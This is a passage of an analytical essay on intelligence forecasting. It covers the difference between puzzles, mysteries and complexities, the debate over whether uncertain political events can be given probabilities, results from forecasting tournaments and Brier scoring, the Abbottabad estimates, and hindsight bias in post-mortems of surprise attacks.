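| Complex | Many causes interact, in patterns that need not repeat | A battlefield or an ecosystem | Probe, then watch what happens |
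| Chaotic | No relationship that anyone can discern | The aftermath of a natural disaster | Act at once to restore some order |

Fishbein and Treverton match puzzles with Snowden's known problems and mysteries with his knowable ones, which leaves complex problems as the new category. The match is poor, partly because "knowable" is an odd word for a question that no available fact can settle. Snowden also sorts problems by how regularly the system behaves, whereas puzzles and mysteries differ in whether an answer exists. How many people belong to a jihadist network tonight is a puzzle because there is a definite number, even though the network itself is complex in Snowden's sense. "Complex" describes the system a question is about, and one system can raise questions of every kind.

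The recommended response, probing, doesn't transfer easily to intelligence either. A company can probe a complex market by selling a new product in two towns, but an American intelligence agency that wants to see how a smuggling network reacts to a closed border has to ask somebody else to close it, because American practice separates intelligence from policy. Treverton acknowledges this in his foreword to Moore's book, writing that sense-making "blurs America's bright white line between intelligence and policy".

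### Wicked problems

Treverton's foreword also treats complexities as much the same as "wicked problems". Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced that term to planning in a 1973 paper on why the standard methods for solving social problems were bound to fail. They listed ten characteristics of such problems, which Moore applies to intelligence.

One of Moore's examples is how best to stem the growth of terrorism in the Middle East. An official who blames unemployment has to decide whether it is caused by the regional economy or the workforce's skills, and each diagnosis leads to a different programme. The way the official states the problem therefore largely determines the solution. The problem is never finally solved, and the official stops when time, money or patience runs out. Answers can be better or worse, but not true or false. Nobody can try them out beforehand, and each attempt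 changes the problem. Argentina's military rulers seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost them to Britain and then lost power. This turned out well for Argentines, but another repressive regime could easily have followed.

Wicked problems share several features with complexities: each is unique, nobody can list all the options, and intervening alters the situation. But a complexity is about what will happen, whereas a wicked problem is about what to do, including what to count as the problem. Everyone at the workshops presumably agreed that a bomb on a train is bad, but they still couldn't list what a terrorist network might try. A city choosing a motorway route may be able to forecast the traffic on each option quite well and still have a wicked problem, because its residents want different things. Rittel and Webber also warn about how people formulate questions, but Fishbein and Treverton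 say more about why forecasts fail.

The label "wicked" is also too easy to apply. Moore calls pandemics wicked partly because scientists still dispute the origin of the 1918 influenza. But that question has a definite answer, so it is a puzzle, though the evidence needed to solve it may be lost. He also concedes that each pandemic ends, whereas wicked problems are supposed to have no clear end point.

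### Warnings that undo themselves

Whether a warning becomes one of Fishbein and Treverton's "self-negating" prophecies depends on how the people who hear it react. Simple arithmetic shows when this happens.

In a hypothetical case, analysts think there is a 40 percent chance that a group will bomb a railway station this month if the station stays open, and a 5 percent chance if the police close it. The minister will close the station if the analysts report a risk of 20 percent or more. Any report at or above that threshold therefore makes the true chance 5 percent, and any report below it leaves the true chance at 40 percent, so no single number they report can be right.

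A warning can still be accurate under some reactions. Suppose the risk is 40 percent without extra guards, and the police add guards in proportion to the warning, so that a reported risk of 10 percent cuts the danger by a tenth. A report of about 29 percent is then accurate, because cutting 40 percent by that fraction leaves about 29 percent. This figure is the solution to q = 0.4 × (1 − q), where q is the reported risk.

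The analysts can avoid the difficulty by giving the minister two forecasts, one for an open station and one for a closed one. Both can be right whatever the minister does. Willmoore Kendall, whom Moore quotes, was an early critic of Sherman Kent. He wanted intelligence to supply "contingent predictions" of this kind because he thought a government must influence the course of events. But only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can check the other forecast.

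When a quiet month follows a warning, outsiders can't easily tell whether the warning worked or was a false alarm. Moore notes that officials may credit the warning with scaring the attacker off, and that agencies get much less blame for false alarms than for missed attacks. Part of the question is a puzzle, since a captured member of the group could reveal whether there was a plan. But no later event will show whether the group would have gone through with it. The group may also have moved to another target. In Moore's example, the terrorists still free after a raid on a safe house move elsewhere and change their methods, and may be just as dangerous as before.

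Self-negation also occurs outside complexities. In the mid-1990s, American diplomats used satellite evidence to talk India out of a nuclear test, which was a fairly simple decision by one government. Forecasts can also have the opposite effect, and Moore warns that overestimating the influence of non-state groups might create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Sense-making

Ordinary analysis, as Fishbein and Treverton define it, breaks a problem into parts, generates hypotheses and tests them against the evidence. That doesn't work well if the right hypothesis isn't on the list. They therefore recommend sense-making, an idea from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. The people in an organisation keep comparing new events with patterns they already know, and when something doesn't fit they work out a story to explain it. (Weick and Snowden were working on closely related ideas, but *The use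 of narrative to understand and respond to complexity* remarks that they virtually ignored each other.)

The obvious danger is that people become attached to the story. In early 1940 French intelligence produced sophisticated studies of German tactics, all supporting the belief that the main attack would come through the plains of Belgium. Aerial photographs showed the Germans building pontoon bridges near the Ardennes forest, and German reconnaissance flights closely followed the later invasion route, but the French general staff did not change its mind. Most of Fishbein and Treverton's proposals are meant to prevent this.

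Agencies usually challenge their assumptions in an occasional large study, which readers soon forget. In early 1941, for example, senior American naval officers wrote a secret report on the possibility of an attack by carrier-based torpedo aircraft. Officials read it with interest and then set it aside, and it doesn't seem to have influenced anyone's thinking just before Pearl Harbor. Fishbein and Treverton would start by replacing such studies with small, frequent discussions tied to incoming reports, and by having software store old hypotheses and bring them back when a relevant keyword appeared.

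Managers should also mix people whose biases differ. Some Wall Street firms pair young staff with colleagues over 50, a practice called barbelling, hoping to combine adventurousness with caution. The mixed team then reasons aloud. At a New England hospital, anaesthesiologists had repeatedly misdiagnosed breathing problems during operations. The whole surgical team, including people who weren't doctors, began discussing the possible causes aloud before deciding on one.

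Next, analysts regularly look for evidence against what they believe. One exercise for this is the premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein. The group imagines that a disaster in its own area has already happened, such as an attack it failed to foresee, and works out how it could have happened and how to prevent it. Klein argues that people are overconfident and that starting from failure makes them less so.

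Aircraft carriers and nuclear plants offer lessons about habits more than techniques. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe studied organisations where conditions change constantly and a mistake could be catastrophic, yet accidents are very rare. Staff there treat a small failure as information about the whole system, distrust quiet periods, and can admit errors safely. Before a repair, mechanics at nuclear plants walk through the system to see whether anybody has altered it, rather than relying on blueprints. The workshop participants thought intelligence agencies did much less of this and usually waited for outside critics to examine their failures.

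All of this takes time, which analysts rarely have. Treverton and Gabbard interviewed analysts across the American agencies for RAND and reported in 2008 that the analysts were working at full speed. Treverton and Gabbard proposed small groups for critical questions, such as how al-Qaeda was changing. These groups would be allowed to consult outsiders, take walks and produce nothing until they had something to say.

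### Whether it improves warning

Fishbein and Treverton ask whether all this could improve warning, and reply that "No one can confidently answer yes". Their case rests on successes in other fields and on speculation about past surprises. They wonder, for instance, whether the navy would have hung torpedo nets at Pearl Harbor if officials had kept discussing the 1941 report, but admit that such questions have no firm answers.

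Successes in other fields are hard to carry over to intelligence. The hospital is probably the best example, since Fishbein and Treverton report a dramatic fall in errors there, though they give no figures. But a surgical team can list most of the reasons a patient might stop breathing, and it finds out within minutes whether it chose correctly. Aircraft carrier crews launch and land planes every day, so they have many small mistakes to learn from. Terrorist attacks on a given country are rare, and the attackers try to deceive the people who study them, as Fishbein and Treverton acknowledge.

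Feedback matters especially because they rely so much on intuition. They cite commodity traders who beat US Marines at simulated combat, but traders learn every day whether they were right. Moore strongly advocates sense-making, but he concludes from the psychological research that intuition can be reliable where conditions are stable and feedback is quick, and is "highly fallible" when predicting what people will do. Complexities are therefore among the questions for which intuition is least reliable.

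Research on looking for contrary evidence has produced mixed results. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list several explanations and try to refute each one. In a small experiment that Moore describes, Robert Folker found that analysts who used this technique did better than those who relied on intuition, although it didn't seem to help experts. A study by the research organisation MITRE did not show that the technique removes the bias towards confirming what one already thinks. Participants recognised the evidence against their view but gave it less weight.

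Moore also compared three studies of whether non-state actors, from charities to terrorist groups, were gaining power. The first came from seminars that the National Intelligence Council held with Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. In the second, students at Mercyhurst College looked at sub-Saharan Africa. In the third, a software company called Least Squares brought social scientists together to study armed groups in Iraq. Moore rated each study low, medium or high on eight aspects of rigour, such as how many hypotheses it considered and whether it consulted specialists. Each rating was worth one to three points, which gave the expert seminars 17 out of 24, the students 19 and the Least Squares team 23. He took this as support for using several structured methods and a diverse team.

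This support is weak. Moore did the scoring himself, with one reviewer who agreed, and gave a medium score where he had no clear evidence either way. Three people who helped him write the chapter describing the studies had also written the Least Squares report. That team got top marks for synthesis even though it ran out of time to formally combine the results of its methods. The scores also measure how thorough the work was, not whether it was right. None of the three studies answered the original question of how much the power of non-state actors had grown.

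The students' ratings pointed to instability in Kenya before violence broke out around its election. But they had rated 42 countries, and Moore doesn't report how the forecasts for the other 41 turned out. The students had also scored low for consulting specialists, so their one visible success doesn't match his measure of rigour very well.

### A different kind, or a mystery less well understood

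If puzzles and mysteries are distinguished by whether an answer exists, complexities aren't a third kind of question. What a terrorist network will do next spring is a mystery because it depends on choices nobody has made yet. Treverton came close to saying this in 2011 when he called complexities "shapeless mysteries-plus" in his foreword to Moore's book. He also suggested that if the agencies failed to get a full picture of Soviet missiles, "puzzle became mystery". By his own definition it was still a puzzle, because the missiles were in their silos and somebody in Moscow could count them. He seems to have been ranking questions by how little analysts know, with complexities as the ones they know least about.

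The features of a complexity don't separate it from a mystery either. Fishbein and Treverton give next year's Russian inflation as an example of a mystery, yet millions of small actors set prices, respond to circumstances, and react to the central bank's forecasts. Competitive markets count as complex in Snowden's scheme for these reasons. Next year's inflation looks manageable because it is a single number whose possible values anyone can divide into ranges.

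The possible answers to almost any question can be listed if the question is coarse enough. "Will terrorists kill more than a hundred people in this country next year?" has two possible answers, while no list of answers to "What will they do?" could be complete. Fishbein and Treverton partly concede this when they treat al-Qaeda's general direction as a mystery and its tactics as a complexity. Both questions concern the same actors, but answering them requires different amounts of detail.

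Their main examples are also evidence that the outcomes could have been listed. The navy's report had described a carrier attack months before Pearl Harbor. In 1989 the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins wrote that governments had nightmares about suicidal hijackers crashing an airliner into a city. Fishbein and Treverton cite both, and say that concern about such a hijacking had "receded from view". Storing hypotheses and reviewing them regularly might help with this failure of memory and attention. By the end of February 1940, the German army had a written plan for the Ardennes, so the French were facing a puzzle and could have learned a great deal from a copy of the plan.

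Complexities still remain partly a distinct category. The resolvable share can't be calculated for a question whose outcomes nobody can list, because entropy is a sum over those outcomes. An analyst can add "something else" to the list and give it a probability, though writers on radical uncertainty doubt that such numbers mean much. Even with a good estimate, nobody would know what to guard. In the same foreword, Treverton recalls young imagery analysts describing how their work had changed. Their agency used to look for Soviet tanks, and when it found one T-72, it knew others would be nearby. Now the analysts were looking for activities and transactions without knowing which ones.

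## Whether mysteries can be given probabilities

An analyst who can list the possible outcomes of a mystery still has to decide whether to assign them probabilities. Treverton gives mixed advice. He writes in Smithsonian that a mystery "cannot be answered; it can only be framed", but in the same article he approves of doctors' "Bayesian mystery framing", which relies on probabilities.

The question "Will the army overthrow the president this year?" can only be answered yes or no. An estimate of 20 percent instead describes how likely a coup looks to someone with certain evidence, and an ambassador can use it to decide whether to send the staff's families home. Treverton can therefore be right that nobody can answer a mystery, even though a probability may be the most useful thing an analyst can say about one. The dispute is over whether such probabilities mean anything.

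### Framing step by step

The coup question shows where analysts use numbers in framing. Suppose the president has ruled a poor country for fifteen years and the analysts' forecast covers one year.

They start by naming the factors that will decide the matter, such as unpaid soldiers, the ambitions of the general who commands the capital's garrison, and the president's plan to hand power to his son. Then they work out how these interact. The soldiers have complained for years without consequence, but they would matter a great deal if the general wanted followers, which he will if he expects the son to dismiss him. Next they list the outcomes: the president stays, the son takes over, the two sides negotiate a departure, the army seizes power, or something else happens.

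The analysts then estimate the probability of a coup. They might look at how often similar governments have fallen to coups, adjust for what is unusual about this one, and settle on 20 percent. They also choose indicators, which are events that would be more likely if a coup were coming than if it were not. They should choose these in advance, because after a coup almost anything can look like a sign of it. One indicator might be that the president moves ammunition out of the garrison's depot. The analysts think he would do this in 60 percent of the years that end in a coup and 20 percent of the years that don't, so it is three times as likely if a coup is coming.

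In the spring, trucks carry the ammunition out of the depot. The estimate can be updated by imagining a hundred years like this one. Twenty end in a coup, and the ammunition moves in 12 of those. Eighty do not, and it moves in 16 of those. The ammunition therefore moves in 28 years, and 12 of them, about 43 percent, end in a coup. The calculation is quicker in odds. The analysts began at 1 to 4, and the ammunition is three times as likely to move in a coup year, so the odds become 3 to 4, or three chances in seven.

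Even after the chosen warning sign appears, a coup is still less likely than not, which is easy to miss in a report without numbers. A second, independent indicator of the same strength would raise the estimate to 69 percent. If the same colonel reported both, the second would add almost nothing.

People who object to numbers usually accept most of this procedure. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King object strongly, but their Prospect article *The radical uncertainties of coronavirus* (2020) praises a simple model of AIDS by Robert May and Roy Anderson. They write that the World Health Organization's elaborate model had badly underestimated the damage. May and Anderson found the critical factor when they saw that the number of sexual partners mattered more than the number of encounters. Kay and King would have analysts stop once they have found such a factor, and treat models as ways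 to organise their thinking.

### The case against numbers

The objection goes back to the American economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for uncertainty that they can't. Knight recognised two ways of measuring risk. A gambler can calculate the odds of a fair die without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate the odds of a fire that way, but can count how many buildings burn. In Knight's other example, a champagne maker treats burst bottles as an ordinary cost because the proportion that burst hardly changes. Most decisions allow neither method, and Knight described them as resting on crude "estimates". He compared forming these to recalling a forgotten name, when the mind wanders until the name appears.

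John Maynard Keynes took a similar view. Kay's *Radical uncertainty* quotes a 1937 passage in which Keynes lists the prospect of a European war among the matters for which nobody can calculate a probability and concludes, "We simply do not know."

Later economists mostly abandoned the distinction, following the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, revealed by the bets the person makes. Ramsey argued that a person whose degrees of belief are inconsistent can be made to lose money. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance of a coup and also a 60 percent chance of no coup. That person should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if there is a coup, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if there isn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and pay exactly a dollar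 whether or not there is a coup. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Kay and King (2020), in *Radical Uncertainty*, revived Knight's distinction under new names. They call uncertainty "resolvable" if looking something up would remove it or if a known probability distribution describes it, as with roulette, and "radical" otherwise. Cottam writes in *What is going on here* that the book likens risk to a puzzle and uncertainty to a mystery.

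These two pairs of terms don't match if a puzzle is a question that already has an answer. The next spin of a roulette wheel hasn't happened yet, but Kay and King call it resolvable. Stalin's unrecorded decision about Yugoslavia has an answer, but nobody can look it up or calculate the odds. Kay and King's example of a puzzle in *Prospect* on 30 March 2020 was whether Britain would have more than 100,000 confirmed coronavirus cases by 15 May. The answer still depended on what the government and sixty-odd million people would do. They use "puzzle" for a question with a precise wording and a checkable answer, and "mystery" for something closer to a vague question, such as how the outbreak would affect the economy. Much of the apparent disagreement between them and the forecasters comes from this difference in vocabulary.

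The first premise of their argument is that probabilities make sense only for a stationary process, meaning one whose causes stay the same or change slowly. Motor accidents and overall mortality in normal times fit that description, but a coup in a particular country this year does not. Others have replied, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out, that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one groups events. Knight noticed the same difficulty. If men were exactly alike and in identical circumstances, he wrote, they would all die at once, so an insurer's death rate exists only because the people in the group differ. The insurer therefore has to judge which people are similar enough to count together. The coup analyst makes the same kind of judgment with far fewer cases, so the estimate is much less reliable, but it is hard to say how many cases it would need to be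 meaningful.

The next premise is that human affairs are not stationary. Beliefs about a virus change how people behave and so how it spreads, whereas beliefs about Venus do not change its orbit. Kay and King's best example is from August 2007, when the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under the bank's models, even one such move should practically never happen. Kay and King rightly conclude that the models were wrong. This is strong evidence against taking a probability straight from a formula fitted to a calm period, but weaker evidence against the estimate of someone who starts with the formula, remembers earlier crashes and raises the probability a good deal in case the formula is wrong.

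Kay and King also deny that personal degrees of belief can supply the missing probabilities. Kay writes that rational people don't bet on most things and say "I don't know" instead, partly because anyone who offers them a bet probably knows more than they do. This is a good reason to decline a bet, but it doesn't refute the idea that people have degrees of belief. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser 2014) describes a test with no opponent. A person can win a prize either if a certain foreign leader falls this year or if an experimenter draws a red marble from an urn with 30 red marbles and 70 black ones. Someone who prefers the urn thinks that the leader's chance of falling is at most 30 percent. The experimenter can change the mix of marbles until the person has no preference, and the share of red marbles is then the person's probability that the leader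 will fall. Knight himself accepted that a man who knew only that an urn held red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were equal.

Governments also can't always decline to bet. Law & Liberty's *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Lies We Tell Ourselves about the Difference*, a mostly sympathetic review of the book, notes that not making a decision is itself a decision. A university that doesn't know whether to close during an epidemic still has to either close or stay open.

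Kay and King instead recommend plans that still work when something unexpected happens. An organisation should build its systems in parts, so that one can fail without the others failing, and keep more in reserve than seems necessary. This is sensible, particularly when nobody can list the possible outcomes. But reserves cost money, and a government that can afford to prepare for only three dangers out of ten has to choose three. If it chooses partly by how likely they are, it is using probabilities without writing them down. Kay and King do this too. They say there is no sensible answer to how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was, but in the same article they call a pandemic in 2020 "not a very likely event".

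### How to score a forecast

A single forecast is hard to judge, since an event with a 20 percent chance still happens one time in five. A large set of forecasts is easier to judge because it can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated analyst gives events a 20 percent chance, about a fifth of them occur.

The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score. For a single forecast, it is the square of the difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 50 percent every time always scores 0.25.

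Suppose three analysts forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. Anna gives five events an 80 percent chance and the other five a 20 percent chance. Four of the first group and one of the second happen, so her Brier score is 0.16. Ben gives every event a 50 percent chance and scores 0.25. He is as well calibrated as Anna, because half of the events happened, but his forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Carl sorts the events into the same groups as Anna but gives them chances of 100 percent and 0 percent, and scores 0.20. He matches Anna at discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't, but his overconfidence makes his score worse than hers.

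### What the forecasting studies found

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent much of the late twentieth century collecting political forecasts from experts and later scoring them. His main project covered forecasts one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat both experts from other fields and simple extrapolations of past rates for events such as leaders losing office. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) say the project never showed that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though reviewers often reported that it had. The project also had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years was futile.

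The 2024 paper provides a little evidence. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had also asked for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. By 2022 he could score them all. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead.

This result is modest, and Tetlock and colleagues chose the questions to give forecasters "a sporting chance". They wanted things that change slowly, with between 5 and 25 percent of cases changing over 25 years. Predicting who would be president of the United States that far ahead would have been hopeless. The samples were small, the forecasters were in a hurry, and the researchers had only a crude measure of expertise. The scores also depend on how history happened to turn out. If Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb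 before 2022, the experts' advantage would have been larger, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

Probabilities over long horizons are also easy to miscalculate. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1 percent every year, independently, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63 percent. Some people average the yearly figures and get 1 percent, and others add them up and get 100 percent. Better evidence on long-range forecasts will come slowly because an experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes.

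There is far more data on short-term forecasts. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran forecasting tournaments with questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. It recruited volunteers, assigned some at random to work in groups, and gave a random selection an hour of training in probability. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers the first two years, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Forecasters who were trained or worked in groups did better, as did those who were more intelligent, more open-minded or knew more about politics.

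Each year the project named the top 2 percent of its forecasters "superforecasters", and they generally stayed ahead of the others in later years. This is the project's most relevant finding about mysteries, because most of its questions were mysteries in the strict sense. If probabilities for political events were meaningless, the best scores in one year would be luck, and the winners should have fallen back to the average in the next.

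These forecasters were volunteers answering somebody else's questions. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made as part of their jobs, using internal reports on the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts, though these did not appear in the finished reports. A typical forecast gave one chance in ten that either of two countries would start a war within six months. Two outside experts then determined what had happened.

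Of the 1,514 forecasts that Mandel and Barnes analysed, 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. The analysts' Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who gave the events' overall frequency as the probability for every question would have scored 0.240. The analysts' forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, against about 20 percent for the best forecasters in Tetlock's early work. The analysts were underconfident. When they said 75 percent, they would have done better to say 90.

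Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that these comparisons were unfair. Of the Canadian forecasts, 96 percent concerned the following year, whereas many of Tetlock's had looked five years ahead or more. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Mandel and Barnes's coders had rated the difficulty of each question, but only after the events, when it is hard to remember that things might have turned out differently. Over similar periods, the best tournament teams had scored about as well as the Canadians.

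The objection about easy questions is serious, but *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study, gives some evidence against it. The study started with 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and translated words such as "likely" into numbers for the 2,013 that could be coded. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again too cautious. The key judgements, which reports put first because they matter most, were as accurate as the rest. However, more than four in ten forecasts were excluded before scoring.

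None of this shows that analysts need numbers rather than words. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 Good Judgment forecasts on 380 questions. They rounded each forecast as if forecasters could choose from only a few expressions of probability, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

| Vocabulary | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
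|---|---|---|
| Two categories ("we judge" that it will or won't) | 31% worse | 562% worse |
| Three (low, medium or high confidence) | 12% worse | 236% worse |
| The seven official phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain" | 0.7% worse | 6% worse |

The figures for superforecasters look more dramatic than they are. Someone who says 98 percent about an event that happens scores 0.0004, and rounding that forecast to 75 percent worsens the score to 0.0625, which is still good. Friedman and colleagues conclude that vagueness throws away information, and they are right about phrases like "we judge". But the average forecaster loses less than a hundredth of their accuracy by using seven well-defined phrases. The ability to use finer distinctions did not depend on education or skill with numbers, so disliking mathematics is not a good reason for analysts to avoid them.

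The rounding test also assumes that the reader knows what each phrase means. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30 percent. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean good odds. The general who wrote the phrase had expected readers to understand it as "not too good". Such misunderstandings probably matter more than any loss shown in the table.

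Stating probabilities in words also makes an agency's record harder to check. One study compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the intelligence services, where analysts traded on the outcomes of events. To score the reports, readers had to guess what probabilities the authors meant. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, a critical commentary, found that the readers' guesses closely followed their own opinions about the events, so the scores may reflect the readers' accuracy rather than the reports'.

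### Odds on a fact: the Abbottabad compound

Analysts need probabilities for puzzles as well as for future events. In the spring of 2011 President Obama's advisers had to judge whether bin Laden was living in the compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, to which the CIA had followed his courier. According to the accounts that Friedman and Zeckhauser collected, the leader of the CIA team put the chance at 95 percent, most people at about 80, the agency's deputy director Michael Morell at 60, and some at 40 or even 30.

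By Kay's reasoning, these numbers were all meaningless. He argues that it makes no sense to give a probability of 0.7 that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg), because "it either is the capital or it is not". But a probability of this kind describes the speaker's evidence, not the city or the compound. Morell's 60 percent meant that he would rather bet on bin Laden being in the compound than on drawing a red marble from an urn with 50 red marbles in 100, but would rather bet on the urn if 70 were red.

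Obama complained afterwards that he had been given "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". He called the matter 50-50 in the meeting and a "55-45 situation" in an interview that WUSF (2014) broadcast. Friedman and Zeckhauser think he was putting the odds at about even. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, argues instead that Obama meant he had to decide without knowing. The 55-45 remark fits Friedman and Zeckhauser's reading slightly better, but he made it on television a week after the raid and may only have meant that it was close.

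Friedman and Zeckhauser think that the president's advisers should have combined the four estimates for him. If the estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent were equally credible, he should have acted on their average, 69 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the lowest figure, because it came from a team told to argue against the evidence. Kay objects in general that different guesses at the same thing don't make a probability distribution. That is true, but a president with four guesses still has to use them somehow, and giving extra weight to the lowest for no stated reason isn't more modest than averaging.

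The difference between 50 and 69 percent could have decided whether the raid was worth ordering. If raiding the wrong house would have been twice as bad as raiding the right one would have been good, then, leaving aside other risks, the raid was worth ordering only if the chance of having the right house was above two thirds. Obama ordered it while calling the odds a coin flip, so he must have weighed the outcomes differently.

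Averaging works only if the advisers share the same evidence, as they apparently did in this case. In another of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts both start with a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and raises the estimate to 30 percent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40 percent. The average is 35 percent, but somebody who knew both facts should put the chance higher than either analyst does. If the two facts are independent signs of an attack, the combined figure is about 84 percent.

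Friedman and Zeckhauser also recommend that analysts state, separately from the odds, how much new information might change them. In the Abbottabad puzzle, a clear photograph of the tall man who walked in the courtyard could have moved the estimate from 60 percent to zero or nearly 100, so it was worth asking whether to wait for one. With a mystery, such as whether there will be a coup next winter, an analyst who says 60 percent may have no such evidence to wait for and may not find out until winter. A president who hears only "60 percent" can't tell how much of the uncertainty new information could resolve.

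### What tournaments leave out

The strong results come from questions that could be scored. IARPA required every question to be clear enough for a judge to record the outcome, and the average forecast in Friedman and colleagues' data was made 76 days before its question closed. Kay and King are right that officials often want to know something vaguer and further off. Forecasting whether a country's cases will pass 100,000 by May, for example, doesn't explain how the epidemic will affect its politics.

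One remedy is to break a vague question into several exact ones. Whether a country is "becoming unstable" might become questions about its currency, the number of large protests and whether the interior minister keeps his job. Each can be scored, but somebody has to choose them, and tournaments do not reward choosing the ones that will turn out to matter. The Canadian reports suggest that the problem is real but limited. Analysts wrote them for officials, not for a contest, yet about 80 percent of the numerical forecasts had a clear outcome. However, Mandel and Barnes left out conditional forecasts, the kind Kendall wanted, which made up 15 percent of the judgements in the reports.

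Scenarios are harder still to score. A scenario is a story about how the future might unfold, and a good one is detailed enough for readers to imagine living through it, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the full sequence has a 33 percent chance. If the first three steps happen but the fourth goes differently, nobody can say whether the scenario was right. It may still have been useful if it helped a ministry notice that the ministry had no plan for the second step.

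The lack of a score is also a problem for Kay and King, who claim that people manage mysteries better with narratives than with probabilities. Their evidence is a series of cases in which someone trusted numbers and fared badly, but as *Law & Liberty* points out, they can't know that ignoring the models would have gone better. Advocates of narrative have hardly tested their method, even compared with the forecasters, who have tested theirs only on a narrow range of questions.

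The most awkward limit for warning is that Brier scores are a poor guide to how well analysts forecast rare disasters. Suppose three analysts forecast every year for a century whether a great war will begin, and one war does. The first says 0 percent every time and scores 0.0100. The second says 1 percent, which is exactly right, and scores 0.0099. The third says 5 percent and scores 0.0115, which is worse than the score of the analyst who thought war impossible. Tetlock and Mellers make the same complaint about their own tournaments. They write that an analyst whose only mistake was to miss World War III "should not expect public acclaim", but the score treats a missed war and a false alarm as equally bad.

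A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would penalize the first analyst without limit. Friedman and colleagues used it to check their results, but first they had to change every forecast of exactly 0 or 100 percent to 1 or 99 percent, because a single mistake at either extreme would have made the score infinite. Those forecasts made up 19 percent of the data.

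## How hindsight makes an open question look solvable

A scoring rule measures forecasters' accuracy from the probabilities they wrote down before the event. Analysts usually haven't recorded such probabilities before a surprise attack, so a committee has to work out afterward what they could have known. Its members already know what happened, which tends to make a question that was largely a mystery look like a puzzle somebody failed to solve.

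*Connecting the Dots* (Gladwell, 2003) shows the effect of hindsight using the 1973 Yom Kippur War, which began when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of 6 October. To someone who knows the attack happened, the signs look clear. Egyptian artillery was in offensive positions, Soviet families were leaving Cairo by air, and a trusted source telephoned at four in the morning to say that the attack would come that day. At the time, there were also reasons to doubt these signs. The Egyptian army had mobilised 19 times since January without going to war. The source's last two warnings had been wrong, and he said the attack would come at sunset, too late in the day for opening air strikes.

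### The question changes

Before the war, Israeli intelligence needed to know whether Egypt would attack. Afterwards, investigators asked when Egypt's leaders had decided to attack, how they had hidden the decision, and which Israeli officer had received which report. These questions had answers, which investigators could find by summoning witnesses and opening their own side's files. But finding them didn't show how well anyone could have judged from the same files in September whether a war was coming.

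The attacks of 11 September led people to stop asking what terrorists would do and start asking how these ones had done it. As with Enron's collapse, this was a new question, not the original mystery turned into a puzzle. In Smithsonian, however, Treverton describes the change as if it happened to the plot itself. He writes that the plan was a mystery until the hijackers boarded their aircraft, and that afterwards "they became a puzzle", because their trail was easy to pick up.

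Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, writes in a chapter on hindsight (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999) that the fundamental question in any post-mortem is whether analysts should have been able to foresee the event from the information available at the time. To answer it, investigators have to estimate how probable the event looked on a certain date. They usually make this estimate after months of reconstructing the plot, when they can easily slip from noticing that the files contained clues to believing that the files pointed to the event.

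### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first measured it in experiments on Israeli students. His *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, describes three of those experiments.

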